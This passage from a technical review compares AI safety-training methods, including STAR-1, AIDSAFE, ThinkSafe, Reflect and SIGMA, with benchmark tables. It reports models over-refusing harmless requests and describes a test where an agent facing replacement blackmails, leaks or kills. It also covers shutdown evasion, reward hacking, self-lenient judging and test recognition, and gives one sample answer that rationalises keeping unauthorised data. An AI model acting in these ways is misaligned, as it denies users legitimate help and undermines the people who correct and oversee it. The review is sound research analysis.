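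The researchers gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into the categories. DeepSeek-R1 was then given each request with the matching policy and generated the reasoning and answer. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 on safety, use of the relevant rules and soundness of reasoning. The researchers kept the 2,368 examples that scored 10 on all three, then cut these to 1,000 by removing examples from the most common sources and categories.

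Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 examples took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. The table shows the average share of safe answers on four benchmarks and average accuracy on five reasoning benchmarks.

| R1-distilled model | Safe before | Safe after | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
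| 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | 74.8% | 76.1% |

The filter had a large effect on safety. Training the two smallest models on 1,000 examples with middling scores gave an average safety rate of 80%, compared with 92% for the top-scoring ones. Training them on SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples whose reasoning doesn't cite a policy, gave 71%.

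However, the STAR-1 models also refused many harmless requests. Two of them answered only 68.9% of the questions in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Adding as many as 915 harmless requests that resembled the original training requests raised this to 78.1%, but lowered the safety rate from 94.0% to 90.3%. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that rules alone can make a model too strict. For example, a model with a rule against helping with cyberattacks would probably refuse an instructor who wants students to attack a simple practice website.

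In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) at Amazon tried to do without a reasoning model as the teacher. Their method, AIDSAFE, uses an ordinary assistant model, Mixtral 8x22B, in every role. The model first lists the possible intentions behind a request and drafts reasoning guided by five short policies. Two agents then take turns correcting the draft until they agree or reach the limit on rounds. A final agent removes repetitive, deceptive or policy-breaking thoughts. The researchers produced 5,000 safety examples this way, plus 5,000 on general requests, and used 90% of them for training.

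| Test | Mistral-7B before | Ordinary safe answers | AIDSAFE | Qwen2.5-7B before | Ordinary safe answers | AIDSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to real users' harmful prompts | 31.0% | 33.5% | 86.0% | 95.5% | 59.4% | 96.5% |
| Safe answers to jailbreaks | 51.1% | 67.0% | 94.0% | 72.8% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
| Harmless questions answered | 98.8% | 87.6% | 91.8% | 99.2% | 98.0% | 93.6% |
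| General knowledge (part of MMLU) | 35.4% | 31.4% | 34.5% | 75.8% | 55.7% | 60.5% |

Both models became much harder to jailbreak, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But Qwen lost 15 points in general knowledge, which seems inconsistent with the paper's description of minimal loss. The models in the "ordinary" columns were trained on the answers in existing datasets, so the comparison changes both the answers and the reasoning.

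The rounds of discussion seem to have mainly reduced over-refusal. When Mixtral instead wrote the reasoning in one pass, the trained models were about as safe but refused more harmless questions.

AIDSAFE also builds preference pairs. The usual method is to sample several answers and rank them by safety, but even the lowest-ranked answers from the trained Mistral model followed the policies closely. AIDSAFE therefore has another model, the "ear-whisperer", write misleading beliefs, and adds them to the prompt when sampling the rejected answer. This resembles RLCD's contrasting prompts, but the search for effective beliefs took 100 rounds.

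### Whether keeping the reasoning helps

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of the reasoning in STAR-1 by deleting it and training on the answers alone. The 1.5B reasoning model's safety rate was 54.1%, compared with 90.3% when the reasoning was included. The rate dropped by 14 points for the 7B model and 5 points for the 8B model. Training on answers alone worked better for ordinary assistants, which answer without a chain of thought. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 97.7% with answers alone and 91.4% with the reasoning included.

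The reasoning therefore seems to help when it matches how the model already works. LLaMA did not normally reason before answering, so it is also unclear whether Sun and colleagues would have benefited from keeping the internal thoughts in 2023.

### Traces that the model writes itself

STAR-1 and AIDSAFE added a teacher, which the original recipe didn't need because OpenAI's model wrote its own training examples. *AlphaAlign* (2025) objected that such methods require intensive supervision and underuse the model's existing safety knowledge.

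*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) removes the teacher and reduces the policy to a two-sentence instruction for harmful requests: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." The model writes its reasoning and refusal with this instruction in its context, and answers harmless requests without any instruction. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, removes unsafe answers, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the rest with the instruction deleted. The method relies on an outside classifier and on a dataset that already labels each request as harmful or harmless.

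The instruction is essential. Without it, the researchers kept a request only if all five sampled answers were safe, which selects requests the model already handles well. Qwen3-8B's average rate of bad outcomes, which combines harmful answers and needless refusals, rose from 19.6% to 21.3% with this data. With the instruction, it fell to 4.5%.

Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with STAR-1 on seven models. ThinkSafe had the better combined safety score on all but the 8B R1-distilled model, where its rate of bad outcomes was 19.1%, compared with 13.6% for STAR-1. But that model refused 12% of harmless XSTest questions after training with STAR-1, compared with 1.6% after ThinkSafe. Its reasoning average fell from 67.7% to 64.5% with STAR-1 and to 67.6% with ThinkSafe.

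This comparison probably understates how well STAR-1 works. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the 7B model trained on STAR-1 gave harmful answers 48% of the time in Lee and colleagues' tests but 1% of the time in Wang and colleagues'. Lee and colleagues trained the model with LoRA, while Wang and colleagues updated all the weights. With only 1,000 examples, LoRA may have changed the model too little.

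Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer test in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*. They updated all the weights of five reasoning models, using requests from SafeChain each time. The table gives averages over the five models. OPSA is their own method, and WildBenign contains harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks in style.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on WildBenign | Reasoning |
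|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain, teacher-written | 41.3% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 63.8% |
| ThinkSafe, self-written | 17.2% | 2.0% | 17.7% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 67.9% |

Models trained on their own traces were much safer than those trained on a teacher's, but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests on WildBenign. XSTest, the only over-refusal test that Lee and colleagues used, barely shows this increase in refusals. Models trained on their own traces scored only one point higher on reasoning on average, and the smallest R1-distilled model reasoned better after training on the teacher's traces.

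ThinkSafe and SafeChain differ in more than which model wrote the text. ThinkSafe's refusals came from a model that had been told to refuse, while SafeChain favours requests that its teacher already answered safely. This difference could explain much of the gap in both safety and over-refusal.

### Why a model's own text may disturb it less

Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect self-written text to do less damage. Let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers to a request, $\alpha$ the share of its answers that pass the safety filter, and $p^+$ the distribution of those passing answers. Suppose a developer trains the model towards some other distribution $r$ that contains only passing answers. Then

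$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[r\,\|\,p]=-\log\alpha+\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[r\,\|\,p^+]$$

The left side measures how far the training target is from the model's current behaviour. The term $-\log\alpha$ is the same for every safe target, and equals 1.61 if 20% of the model's answers pass. The remaining term is zero only when the target is the model's own safe answers, so any teacher that writes differently adds to the distance, even a teacher no larger than the student.

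ThinkSafe doesn't quite reach this minimum, because the instruction to refuse changes which safe answers the model writes. It gets closer than teacher-written data only if this distortion is smaller than the teacher's. A short distance also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its reasoning ability, and Qwen3-8B's reasoning improved after training on STAR-1's teacher-written data.

Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, gives some support. Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1's. However, repetitive refusals would also have low perplexity, regardless of their source.

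The best evidence comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who had Qwen3-1.7B and the 1.5B R1-distilled model write traces with the same refusal instruction, then trained each model on the other's traces. Both lost reasoning ability, and Qwen lost 22.6 points. The two models are similar in size, so a gap in capability is unlikely to explain the losses.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote existing safety data to fit the target model's own style. Training on the rewritten data improved average reasoning accuracy by 21.2% and 30.2% on two datasets, compared with training on the original text. Larger shifts in style were associated with larger losses in reasoning.

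Fu and colleagues argue that training on fixed examples causes damage even when the model wrote them. They compared a model's next-word probabilities with and without a safety instruction. The differences peaked in the first 10 tokens of the response, where words such as "Sure" or "Here" often begin a harmful answer. Ordinary fine-tuning weights every token of a long trace equally, so most of the training goes into text that has little to do with the decision to refuse.

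OPSA applies a method close to Ye and colleagues' on-policy context distillation to refusals. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model that also sees an instruction, which for harmless requests is to be helpful. Training changes little on tokens where the model and the teacher already agree.

On average, models kept nearly all their reasoning ability after OPSA, but its effect on over-refusal was uneven. Qwen3-1.7B refused 20.8% of WildBenign requests after OPSA and 7.6% after ThinkSafe. OPSA is also slow. In Lee and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a similar procedure took 37 hours, while ThinkSafe took about three, including the time to generate its data.

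The wording of the instruction matters too. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 versions and measured how often each turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. They then trained three models with three of the versions, whose success rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In each model, the more effective instruction produced the safer result. Developers can use this check to choose between wordings of a rule without first training a model on each.

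### Principles supplied at run time

A model trained with OpenAI's recipe learns one policy, and a hospital or school may want another. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) leave the principles in the prompt and have the model apply them in several steps. The model drafts an answer, then rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it critiques and revises the draft. This requires no training, and the researchers found that it reduced serious violations in particular. The drafts and revisions can also serve as training data.

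But prompting can't make the model better at judging its own drafts. In a follow-up, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the model to carry out the process. They used 125 principles based on what people said they wanted from AI, such as being friendly or presenting information in an age-appropriate way. Each training prompt came with a random selection of these principles, so the model couldn't do well by memorising a fixed list.

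In the first stage, the model being trained wrote a draft with 8 to 15 principles in its prompt. GPT-4.1 did everything else: it assessed the draft, decided whether to keep it, and wrote the critique and revision. The researchers fine-tuned the model to produce the whole sequence in one response. In the second stage, they used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The reward was a weighted sum:

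$$R=w_f f+w_d d+w_v v+w_b b+w_k k-w_\ell\,\ell$$

Here $f$ scores the format, and $d$ is 1, 0 or −1 depending on whether a judge prefers the draft to the original model's answer. The term $v$ similarly compares the revision with the draft, and $b$ is a bonus for winning both comparisons. The term $k$ reflects the final answer's rank within the group, and $\ell$ is a penalty for excess length. Without $d$, the model could increase $v$ by writing worse drafts, which are easier to improve.

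Bell and colleagues trained five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and tested them on 16 new principles, with Claude Opus 4.8 as judge. The trained models beat the original models, which had the same principles in a system prompt, in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. They beat the prompted version of Reflect in 66.8% to 86.9%. On a smaller set of comparisons, the majority of human annotators preferred the trained model 85.3% of the time, and Claude preferred it 91.3% of the time.

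The trained models beat prompted Reflect partly because they revised their drafts more often. When both versions revised, the 7B Olmo model's win rate fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, a lead that could be chance, while Tülu-3-8B's stayed high at 82.9%. The trained models' final answers were also twice as long on average (568 tokens against 284), but win rates against prompted Reflect changed little when the researchers limited the comparison to shorter answers. The original models' answers averaged 238 tokens, so length may account for some of the larger margin over system prompts.

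The improvement carried over less reliably to professional standards. With medical principles, the trained models beat system prompts in 63% to 91% of comparisons. With financial principles, they won 52% to 82%, and the lowest result, from Mistral-7B, was no better than a tie.

GPT models also acted as the judge during reinforcement learning, so the trained models might simply have learned the GPT models' preferences. To test this, Bell and colleagues repeated the second stage on Tülu-3-8B with the original Tülu as the judge.

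| Training of Tülu-3-8B | Wins against system prompt | Wins against prompted Reflect |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| Both stages, original Tülu as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| Both stages, GPT judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

Tülu's own judgments produced about two thirds as much improvement as the GPT judge's. A model can evidently recognise a better answer under a set of principles before it can reliably write one. But this version still relied on a stronger teacher, because it began from traces that GPT-4.1 had mostly written.

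A model that follows whatever principles it receives could be easy to misuse. SAMI, for example, also learned to give harmful answers on request. Reflect-Reasoning seems to avoid this problem. When given harmful principles, its models complied with harmful requests less than 1% of the time, about as rarely as before training. This is probably because its training principles were all benign, whereas SAMI's deliberately included harmful ones.

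## Models that write and grade their own alignment tasks

Using an outside judge, such as the GPT models in Reflect-Reasoning, makes training depend on a stronger model again. Other developers have the model judge itself. SIGMA, published in October 2026, takes this the furthest by having one open-weight model write ethical dilemmas based on a model spec (a longer document that states how a model should behave and why), write a rubric of yes-or-no grading criteria for each dilemma, and grade its own answers.

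### Self-rewarding models

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used LLaMA-2-70B as its own judge. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score answers, chosen because their scores agreed with human rankings. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and scored each out of five, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The best and worst answers became a preference pair for DPO, and the improved model judged the next round.

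The model's AlpacaEval win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of self-judged training and to 20.4% after two. Its answers also more than doubled in length, which probably explains part of the gain. The human-ranked scoring examples had already raised the model's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%, and self-judged training raised it only slightly further, to 81.7%. None of the scoring criteria concerned harm, and Yuan and colleagues left safety tests for future work.

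In later versions, the model also judged its own judgments, according to *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). The paper also reports that the existing methods did poorly at mathematics.

### Self-judging in released open-weight models

Two large Chinese open-weight models judged answers as part of their own training. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a Constitutional AI approach for general tasks that software can't check. The developers give DeepSeek-V3 written principles as extra input, have it vote on answers, and use the votes as feedback. They credit the method with significantly better results in subjective evaluations.

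*Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot AI's technical report, describes a model that compares its own answers in pairs using written rules. Three general rules call for clarity, natural conversation, and objectivity without flattery. To discourage reward hacking, two other rules prohibit an answer from opening with praise for the user or the question and from explaining why it is a good answer. The second prohibition closely resembles the rule against self-praise that Sun and colleagues wrote in 2023. Human annotators add rules for particular contexts.

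K2's developers first trained it to judge using open and in-house preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, they keep updating the judge on tasks with checkable results, in the hope that this also improves its judgment on other tasks.

The K2 paper also acknowledges that the rules may lead K2 to overstate its certainty, because they penalise phrases such as "I might be wrong" and favour decisive answers. A more accurate judge wouldn't fix this, because the fault is in the rules. None of the general rules K2 uses to judge answers is mainly about harm, and its safety training starts from human-written prompts.

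### How SIGMA writes its dilemmas

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), at Apple and Johns Hopkins University, apply self-judging to safety in *SIGMA*. They used Qwen 3.6-27B, a reasoning model already trained as an assistant, and gave it a model spec adapted largely from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The spec has eight principles in three chapters, on safety, ethics and helpfulness. It explains the reasons for each principle and gives safety priority in genuine conflicts, but also warns against refusing ordinary requests.

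The researchers also supplied 12 domains, such as medicine and education, and three threats: a user who may intend harm, outside material such as a web page that may contain planted instructions, and a model that may act to protect its own goals or avoid oversight.

Qwen writes short contrasts between good and bad conduct, then turns each into a situation in one of the domains. In a separate call, it removes unsuitable or repetitive situations, leaving 935.

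Qwen then works as an agent that edits files and runs commands. For each scenario, it writes two nearly identical tasks that differ in one fact, and that fact should change the right response. A model that always helps or always refuses will therefore get one of the two wrong. Each task includes a prompt, a rubric, a good response and usually two bad ones. When Qwen submits the pair, the system runs three checks, with Qwen itself as the judge:

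| Check | What Qwen does | Condition for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Grades the sample responses by the rubric | Good responses meet every criterion, and bad ones fail the criteria they were written to fail |
| Fit with the spec | Compares the rubrics and good responses with the spec | The rubrics don't contradict the spec, and the good responses don't violate it |
| Difficulty | Answers the prompts without seeing the spec | At least one of the answers fails a criterion |

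If a check fails, Qwen receives an explanation and can revise the pair until its budget runs out. The researchers ran this process eight times per scenario, each time emphasising a different principle. About 95% of the runs succeeded, producing 7,137 pairs, or 14,274 prompts.

### A worked pair

In one published pair, an AI assistant manages the knowledge base of an ecological monitoring project. The assistant retrieves information faster when it keeps data from earlier phases. Dr. Chen, a researcher, requests an analysis that combines Phase 2 data with current Phase 4 data, and Dr. Vasquez, the project lead, approves.

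In one version, Vasquez adds that the assistant may keep the Phase 2 data for future queries. In the other, Vasquez approves a one-time analysis and doesn't authorise keeping the data. Both prompts ask what the assistant would do and why. Qwen wrote these criteria, shortened here:

| If the assistant may keep the data | If the approval is for one analysis only |
|---|---|
| Proposes the combined analysis | Doesn't keep the Phase 2 data afterwards |
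| Proposes keeping the Phase 2 data | Recognises that the approval covers only this analysis |
| Cites the lead's authorisation | Proposes the combined analysis |
| Adds no unnecessary restrictions | Doesn't use faster retrieval as a reason to keep the data |
| Describes the content or structure of the analysis | Acquires nothing beyond what the task requires |
| Uses the authorised change queue | Suggests how to handle future requests |

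In one of the bad responses to the one-time version, the assistant argues that "one-time" describes the analysis and doesn't limit what it may remember. Qwen wrote this response to fail three of the six criteria.

### From rubrics to rewards

Qwen grades an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ in two ways. Let $e_j$ be 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ of the rubric and 0 otherwise. Let $a_k$ be 1 if it follows section $k$ of the spec and 0 otherwise. Then

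$$R_{\text{rubric}}(x,y)=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e_j,\qquad R_{\text{spec}}(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}a_k$$

where $M$ is the number of criteria and $K$ the number of spec sections that Qwen considers relevant. It judges each criterion and each section in a separate call, and sees only the final answer, without the reasoning behind it.

For the fine-tuned version, SIGMA-SFT, Qwen writes 16 answers to each prompt with the spec in view. The researchers keep the one with the highest rubric score among those that fully satisfy the spec:

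$$y^*=\arg\max_{y_i:\;R_{\text{spec}}(x,y_i)=1}R_{\text{rubric}}(x,y_i)$$

They then delete the spec and train Qwen on the prompt, the reasoning and the chosen answer, much as in OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

SIGMA-RL instead trains the original Qwen with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method also used for Reflect-Reasoning. The reward is the product of the two scores:

$$R(x,y)=R_{\text{rubric}}(x,y)\cdot R_{\text{spec}}(x,y)$$

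Because the two scores are multiplied, a low score on either one reduces the whole reward. Suppose an answer fails three of six criteria, as the one with the "one-time" excuse should, and follows three of four relevant sections. Its reward is 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.38. The rubric marks keeping the data as a serious failure, but the formula gives every criterion the same weight, so an answer can break the central rule and still earn a moderate reward.

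### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested the models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm measures how far an agent with tools carries out harmful requests, and how well it completes similar harmless ones. In Agentic Misalignment, an email agent learns that its company plans to replace it, and has a chance to blackmail someone, leak information or commit murder. InstrumentalEval covers behaviour such as evading shutdown and deceiving people. SycophancyEval measures how often a model's final answer is correct after a user challenges it.

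For comparison, Qwen also wrote 14,976 simpler prompts from the same domains and threats, without the spec or rubrics. The researchers used these for their own versions of Deliberative Alignment and the critique-and-revision stage of Constitutional AI. They also trained Qwen on the teacher-written STAR-1 data. The table gives percentages or scores out of 100. Higher is better for harmless tasks and SycophancyEval, and lower is better for the rest.

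| Model | AgentHarm, harmful tasks | AgentHarm, harmless tasks | Agentic Misalignment | InstrumentalEval | SycophancyEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 22.6 | 76.6 | 79.1 | 56.6 | 84.2 |
| STAR-1 | 16.3 | 65.3 | 27.2 | 52.6 | 83.6 |
| Constitutional AI | 26.0 | 78.3 | 35.3 | 50.0 | 82.5 |
| Deliberative Alignment, SFT | 15.5 | 71.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 86.7 |
| SIGMA-SFT | 14.8 | 76.7 | 3.8 | 19.7 | 86.3 |
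| Deliberative Alignment, RL | 16.4 | 74.8 | 25.1 | 36.8 | 83.2 |
| SIGMA-RL, spec score only | 26.7 | 78.1 | 16.0 | 43.4 | 84.2 |
| SIGMA-RL | 14.9 | 76.9 | 9.0 | 28.9 | 85.9 |

SIGMA trained the model only on single prompts, but the model also behaved much better as an agent over many steps. Its Agentic Misalignment score fell from 79.1% to 3.8%, with about four fifths of the remaining cases in the blackmail scenario and the rest in the murder scenario. The benchmark samples three scenarios 300 times each, so it measures behaviour in those scenarios precisely but can't show how widely the improvement extends. The training also covered the benchmark's theme, since one of SIGMA's threats is a model that puts its own goals first.

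Much of the improvement comes from distilling the model's reasoning about the spec, which Deliberative Alignment also does. With the simpler prompts, Deliberative Alignment cut Agentic Misalignment to 11.6%. SIGMA-SFT is clearly better on that benchmark, but its leads on harmful AgentHarm tasks and InstrumentalEval are small and could be due to chance. Its five-point lead on harmless tasks is also uncertain.

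The comparison with STAR-1 doesn't settle whether a model's own data is better than data from a strong teacher. STAR-1's teacher, DeepSeek-R1, is more than a year older than Qwen 3.6, and STAR-1's data consists mainly of harmful requests, with no workplace dilemmas of this kind.

Both rewards seem to matter in reinforcement learning. With the spec score alone, the harmful-task score rose from 22.6 to 26.7. That rise could be chance, but the gap between 26.7 and the full method's 14.9 is much larger. One likely reason is that general principles help the judge little when a pair differs in a single fact, whereas the rubric states what that fact requires. With the rubric alone, the harmful-task score was 16.1, but training did little to improve results on Agentic Misalignment.

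Training slightly reduced the models' general ability. SIGMA-SFT's accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 85.2% to 82.0%, and its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 86.8% to 84.7%. SIGMA-RL scored 84.2% and 87.0% on the same tests, but followed formatting and similar instructions less well than the original model (88.4% against 91.5%). Refusals of harmless XSTest questions stayed below 2% throughout. XSTest can miss over-refusal, as Fu and colleagues' results showed, so the steady score on harmless AgentHarm tasks is better evidence that the models stayed helpful.

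### Changing the spec, the reasoning and the data

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen on answers written under other versions of the spec, keeping the tasks the same. Removing the chapter on helpfulness reduced misalignment the most, but the score on harmless tasks fell to 66.8, compared with 76.6 for the original Qwen. A version with only that chapter did little against harmful requests. Detailed rules worked about as well as explanations of the values behind each principle, and both worked better than the principles' titles alone.

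The models rely heavily on reasoning before they answer. When the researchers turned reasoning off, SIGMA-SFT's Agentic Misalignment rate rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, and SIGMA-RL's from 9.0% to 32.5%. The original Qwen's rate without reasoning was 84.0%, so more than half of the improvement remained.

The training methods also produce different reasoning. In a published example, both models decide against acting covertly, but SIGMA-SFT cites principles by code and quotes the spec, which isn't in its prompt, while SIGMA-RL doesn't mention the spec. Training on written reasoning might make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what a model will do, a possibility Zhang and colleagues leave for future study. SIGMA-RL may carry less of this risk because its training rewards only the final answer.

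The revision loop also helped. When the researchers trained SIGMA-RL on Qwen's first valid drafts, before any feedback, Agentic Misalignment was 20.3%, compared with 9.0% with revision. The whole increase came from blackmail, which rose from 26.7% to 61.0%. The harmful-task score was slightly better without revision, and sycophancy barely changed.

Training SIGMA-SFT on more than two task pairs per scenario, a quarter of the full data, did not reduce its Agentic Misalignment rate further. The rate was 9.8% with one pair, 1.1% with two, 3.3% with four and 3.8% with eight.

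### Shared blind spots

Qwen writes the rubrics, checks them, answers the prompts and grades the answers. The checks can catch contradictions, such as a good response that fails its own rubric, but not a mistake that Qwen makes in every role. If Qwen misinterprets a principle, it may write a rubric containing that error, approve the rubric, and reward answers that share the error.

The ecological monitoring pair may contain such a mistake. Vasquez says that the assistant *may* keep the data, but the rubric requires it to. One of the bad responses fails because the assistant clears the data after the analysis "to be safe." Yet under the spec, the model should avoid gaining capabilities beyond what the task requires, even when a user or operator offers more. Keeping one dataset may be too minor to count, and the spec also discourages needless caution. Still, a human reviewer might well have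 removed that criterion, because it rewards the assistant for accepting access it doesn't need.

Some of the checks could let flawed rubrics through. The instructions for the spec check tell Qwen to approve a rubric when it is unsure. The difficulty check doesn't separate hard tasks from bad rubrics, because a pair also looks difficult when a sensible answer fails a mistaken criterion.

Models can also grade their own answers generously. In *Evaluating 5W3H Structured Prompting for Intent Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 scored answers on how well they met the user's goal. Its own answers averaged 4.92 to 5.00, while Qwen's and Kimi's averaged 3.67 to 4.48. The paper attributes the difference to self-serving bias, although DeepSeek's answers may also have been better.

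A judge that is equally generous to all answers should do little harm in SIGMA-RL, because GRPO compares Qwen's answers with one another. Generosity matters more for the fine-tuned version, which keeps only answers rated as fully satisfying the spec. In a pilot test, every spec-guided answer to a sample of the simpler prompts passed the spec judge. The pilot doesn't show whether Qwen followed the spec every time or the judge was too lenient.

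Fixed criteria should make grading more reliable. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that AI judges sometimes invent criteria, and *RubricBench* (2026) argues that judges without explicit criteria often make up critiques to justify biased verdicts. But in SIGMA the judge also writes the criteria, so its biases can affect those instead.

There is some evidence that self-written rubrics can work about as well as outside ones. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with checkable outcomes. The model succeeded 72.3% of the time when it wrote and scored its own rubrics, compared with 73.1% when a much stronger Kimi model did both. Training it to write better rubrics raised its success rate to 74.8%, but that training used verified outcomes. Alignment dilemmas have no verified outcomes, so nothing would correct a rubric that is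 consistently wrong.

Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded SIGMA's results on the safety benchmarks, so Qwen must have learned more than how to score well under its own grading. These tests could still miss a blind spot that none of their scenarios covers.

The model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Zhang and colleagues list this as a possible limitation, and training on thousands of invented dilemmas could make it more likely. In the published reasoning example, SIGMA-SFT first identifies the scenario as a "classic jailbreak/adversarial prompt". That description is accurate, since the prompt tells the model to ignore ethics and safety checks, but a real workplace conflict might look less like a test.

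## How much human and proprietary supervision remains

Zhang and colleagues list only a model spec and some high-level prompts as SIGMA's inputs. They started from Qwen 3.6-27B, which was already an assistant, and their list leaves out whatever supervision Alibaba used to make it one. Other research groups in this field report similarly small inputs, and each group decides what to count.

### The counts by kind of supervision

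This table covers what each method used in training, whether or not its developers counted it.

| Method | Headline claim | Example answers | Preference labels | Prompts | Principles | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Align | Fewer than 300 lines | 5 exemplars and 910 adapted Vicuna pairs | None | 195 human-written seeds, with the rest by LLaMA | 16, by the researchers | Base model |
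| SALMON | 6 demonstrations, 0 preference labels | 6 exemplars, one of them borrowed | 320,000 from people, plus the model's own | About 157,500 from existing datasets | 31, plus 3 against reward hacks | Base model |
| Hugging Face's rebuild | Only the principles | ChatGPT conversations and revisions by Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | About 42,600 from Anthropic's data | Anthropic's | Base model |
| Zhang's first rebuild | About 10 principles | GPT-4 answers and the model's own revisions | About 6,000 from GPT-4o | Harmful questions from Anthropic's data | Anthropic's | Llama 3-8B |
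| Reflect-Reasoning | No human-annotated training data | Critiques and revisions by GPT-4.1 | GPT judgments during reinforcement learning | At most 28,326 from four public datasets | 125, drawn from what people said they wanted | Five models already tuned to follow instructions |
| SIGMA | A model spec and high-level prompts | The model's own | The model's own scores | 14,274, all by the model | A spec adapted largely from Anthropic's | Trained assistant |

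Four of the six methods draw on the same public dataset of human preferences from Anthropic. SALMON used its labels. Hugging Face, Zhang, and Bell and colleagues used only its prompts, many of which people had written to provoke a harmful answer. Writing such prompts takes some skill, and Anthropic's researchers had already decided what counted as harm. A project that avoids human labels can therefore still depend on another lab's human data to define what a dangerous request looks like.

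### What the first Dromedary left out

Of the six headline claims, Self-Align's comes closest to a full count of the supervision used. The 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and 5 exemplars total 216 items, and each exemplar runs to several lines, so "fewer than 300 lines" seems about right for what it includes. The count even includes 175 of the seed prompts that other researchers wrote for Self-Instruct.

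The largest omission from the count is the 910 question-and-answer pairs that Sun and colleagues adapted from the Vicuna project. Adding them would bring the total to 1,126 items, more than three times the advertised limit. But these pairs only helped the model identify itself as Dromedary and made up about 0.35% of the engraved model's training data, so they can't explain why it declined to help someone rob a shop.

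Sun and colleagues also borrowed some of the wording for generating new requests from Alpaca. They wrote the long prompt that made the answers more verbose themselves, but they didn't count it either. In the chat evaluation, one of the worked examples in Dromedary's prompt came from Vicuna's code. It can't have affected training, but it may have raised the scores.

The researchers probably also modeled Dromedary's exemplars on ChatGPT's style. The exemplars contain the phrase "As an AI language model" and say that the assistant's knowledge ends in September 2021, both of which match ChatGPT's answers in early 2023. The date doesn't fit LLaMA well, because Meta trained it on copies of Wikipedia from the summer of 2022. OpenAI had used a lot of human feedback to work out how an assistant should sound, and anyone who had used ChatGPT could imitate the result without training a model on its answers,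 as distillation usually does.

### Where Dromedary-2's data came from

SALMON's headline count leaves out far more. The first Dromedary learned from requests that LLaMA had made up. For Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues used people's requests and existing task collections instead:

| Source | Prompts | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 90,000 | ChatGPT users who shared their conversations |
| OpenOrca | 40,000 | Earlier collections of language tasks |
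| Dolly | 10,000 | Employees of the software company Databricks |
| OpenAssistant | 10,000 | Volunteers |
| MATH, for reinforcement learning only | 7,500 | Mathematics problems |

The prompts include only the first message of each conversation, without the answers, so they show the model what people ask for but not how to reply. The ShareGPT prompts may favour tasks that suit a chatbot, because people are more likely to share a conversation that went well.

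The researchers also had to know what kind of question each prompt was, because the length bonus and the sampling of principles both depended on it. The existing datasets that prompts come from largely supply this information.

The researchers write in the introduction that they manually crafted six exemplars, but explain in an appendix that they took the sixth, about a child's birthday party, directly from FastChat, the code behind Vicuna. They don't say who wrote it. It opens with "Of course! Here are some creative ideas" and ends by wishing the reader a great celebration. This closely resembles how ChatGPT wrote at the time, though a person could also have written it.

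Who wrote this exemplar matters more than it would for most single examples, because it made the verbose cloning stage unnecessary and the researchers chose it to teach the model a particular answer layout. If ChatGPT wrote it, Dromedary-2 learned that layout from a proprietary model, although Sun and colleagues classify Dromedary-2 as non-distilled.

The 320,000 preference labels are the largest omission. Before training the reward model on synthetic comparisons, Sun and colleagues trained it on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic and 160,000 from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP). They describe the second set as "synthetic preferences", which is misleading because its labels come from votes on Reddit. If a later comment has a higher score than an earlier one in the same thread, the dataset treats the later comment as the preferred answer. Although nobody directly compared the two comments,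 the label is inferred from real people's votes.

### Two papers, two ways of counting

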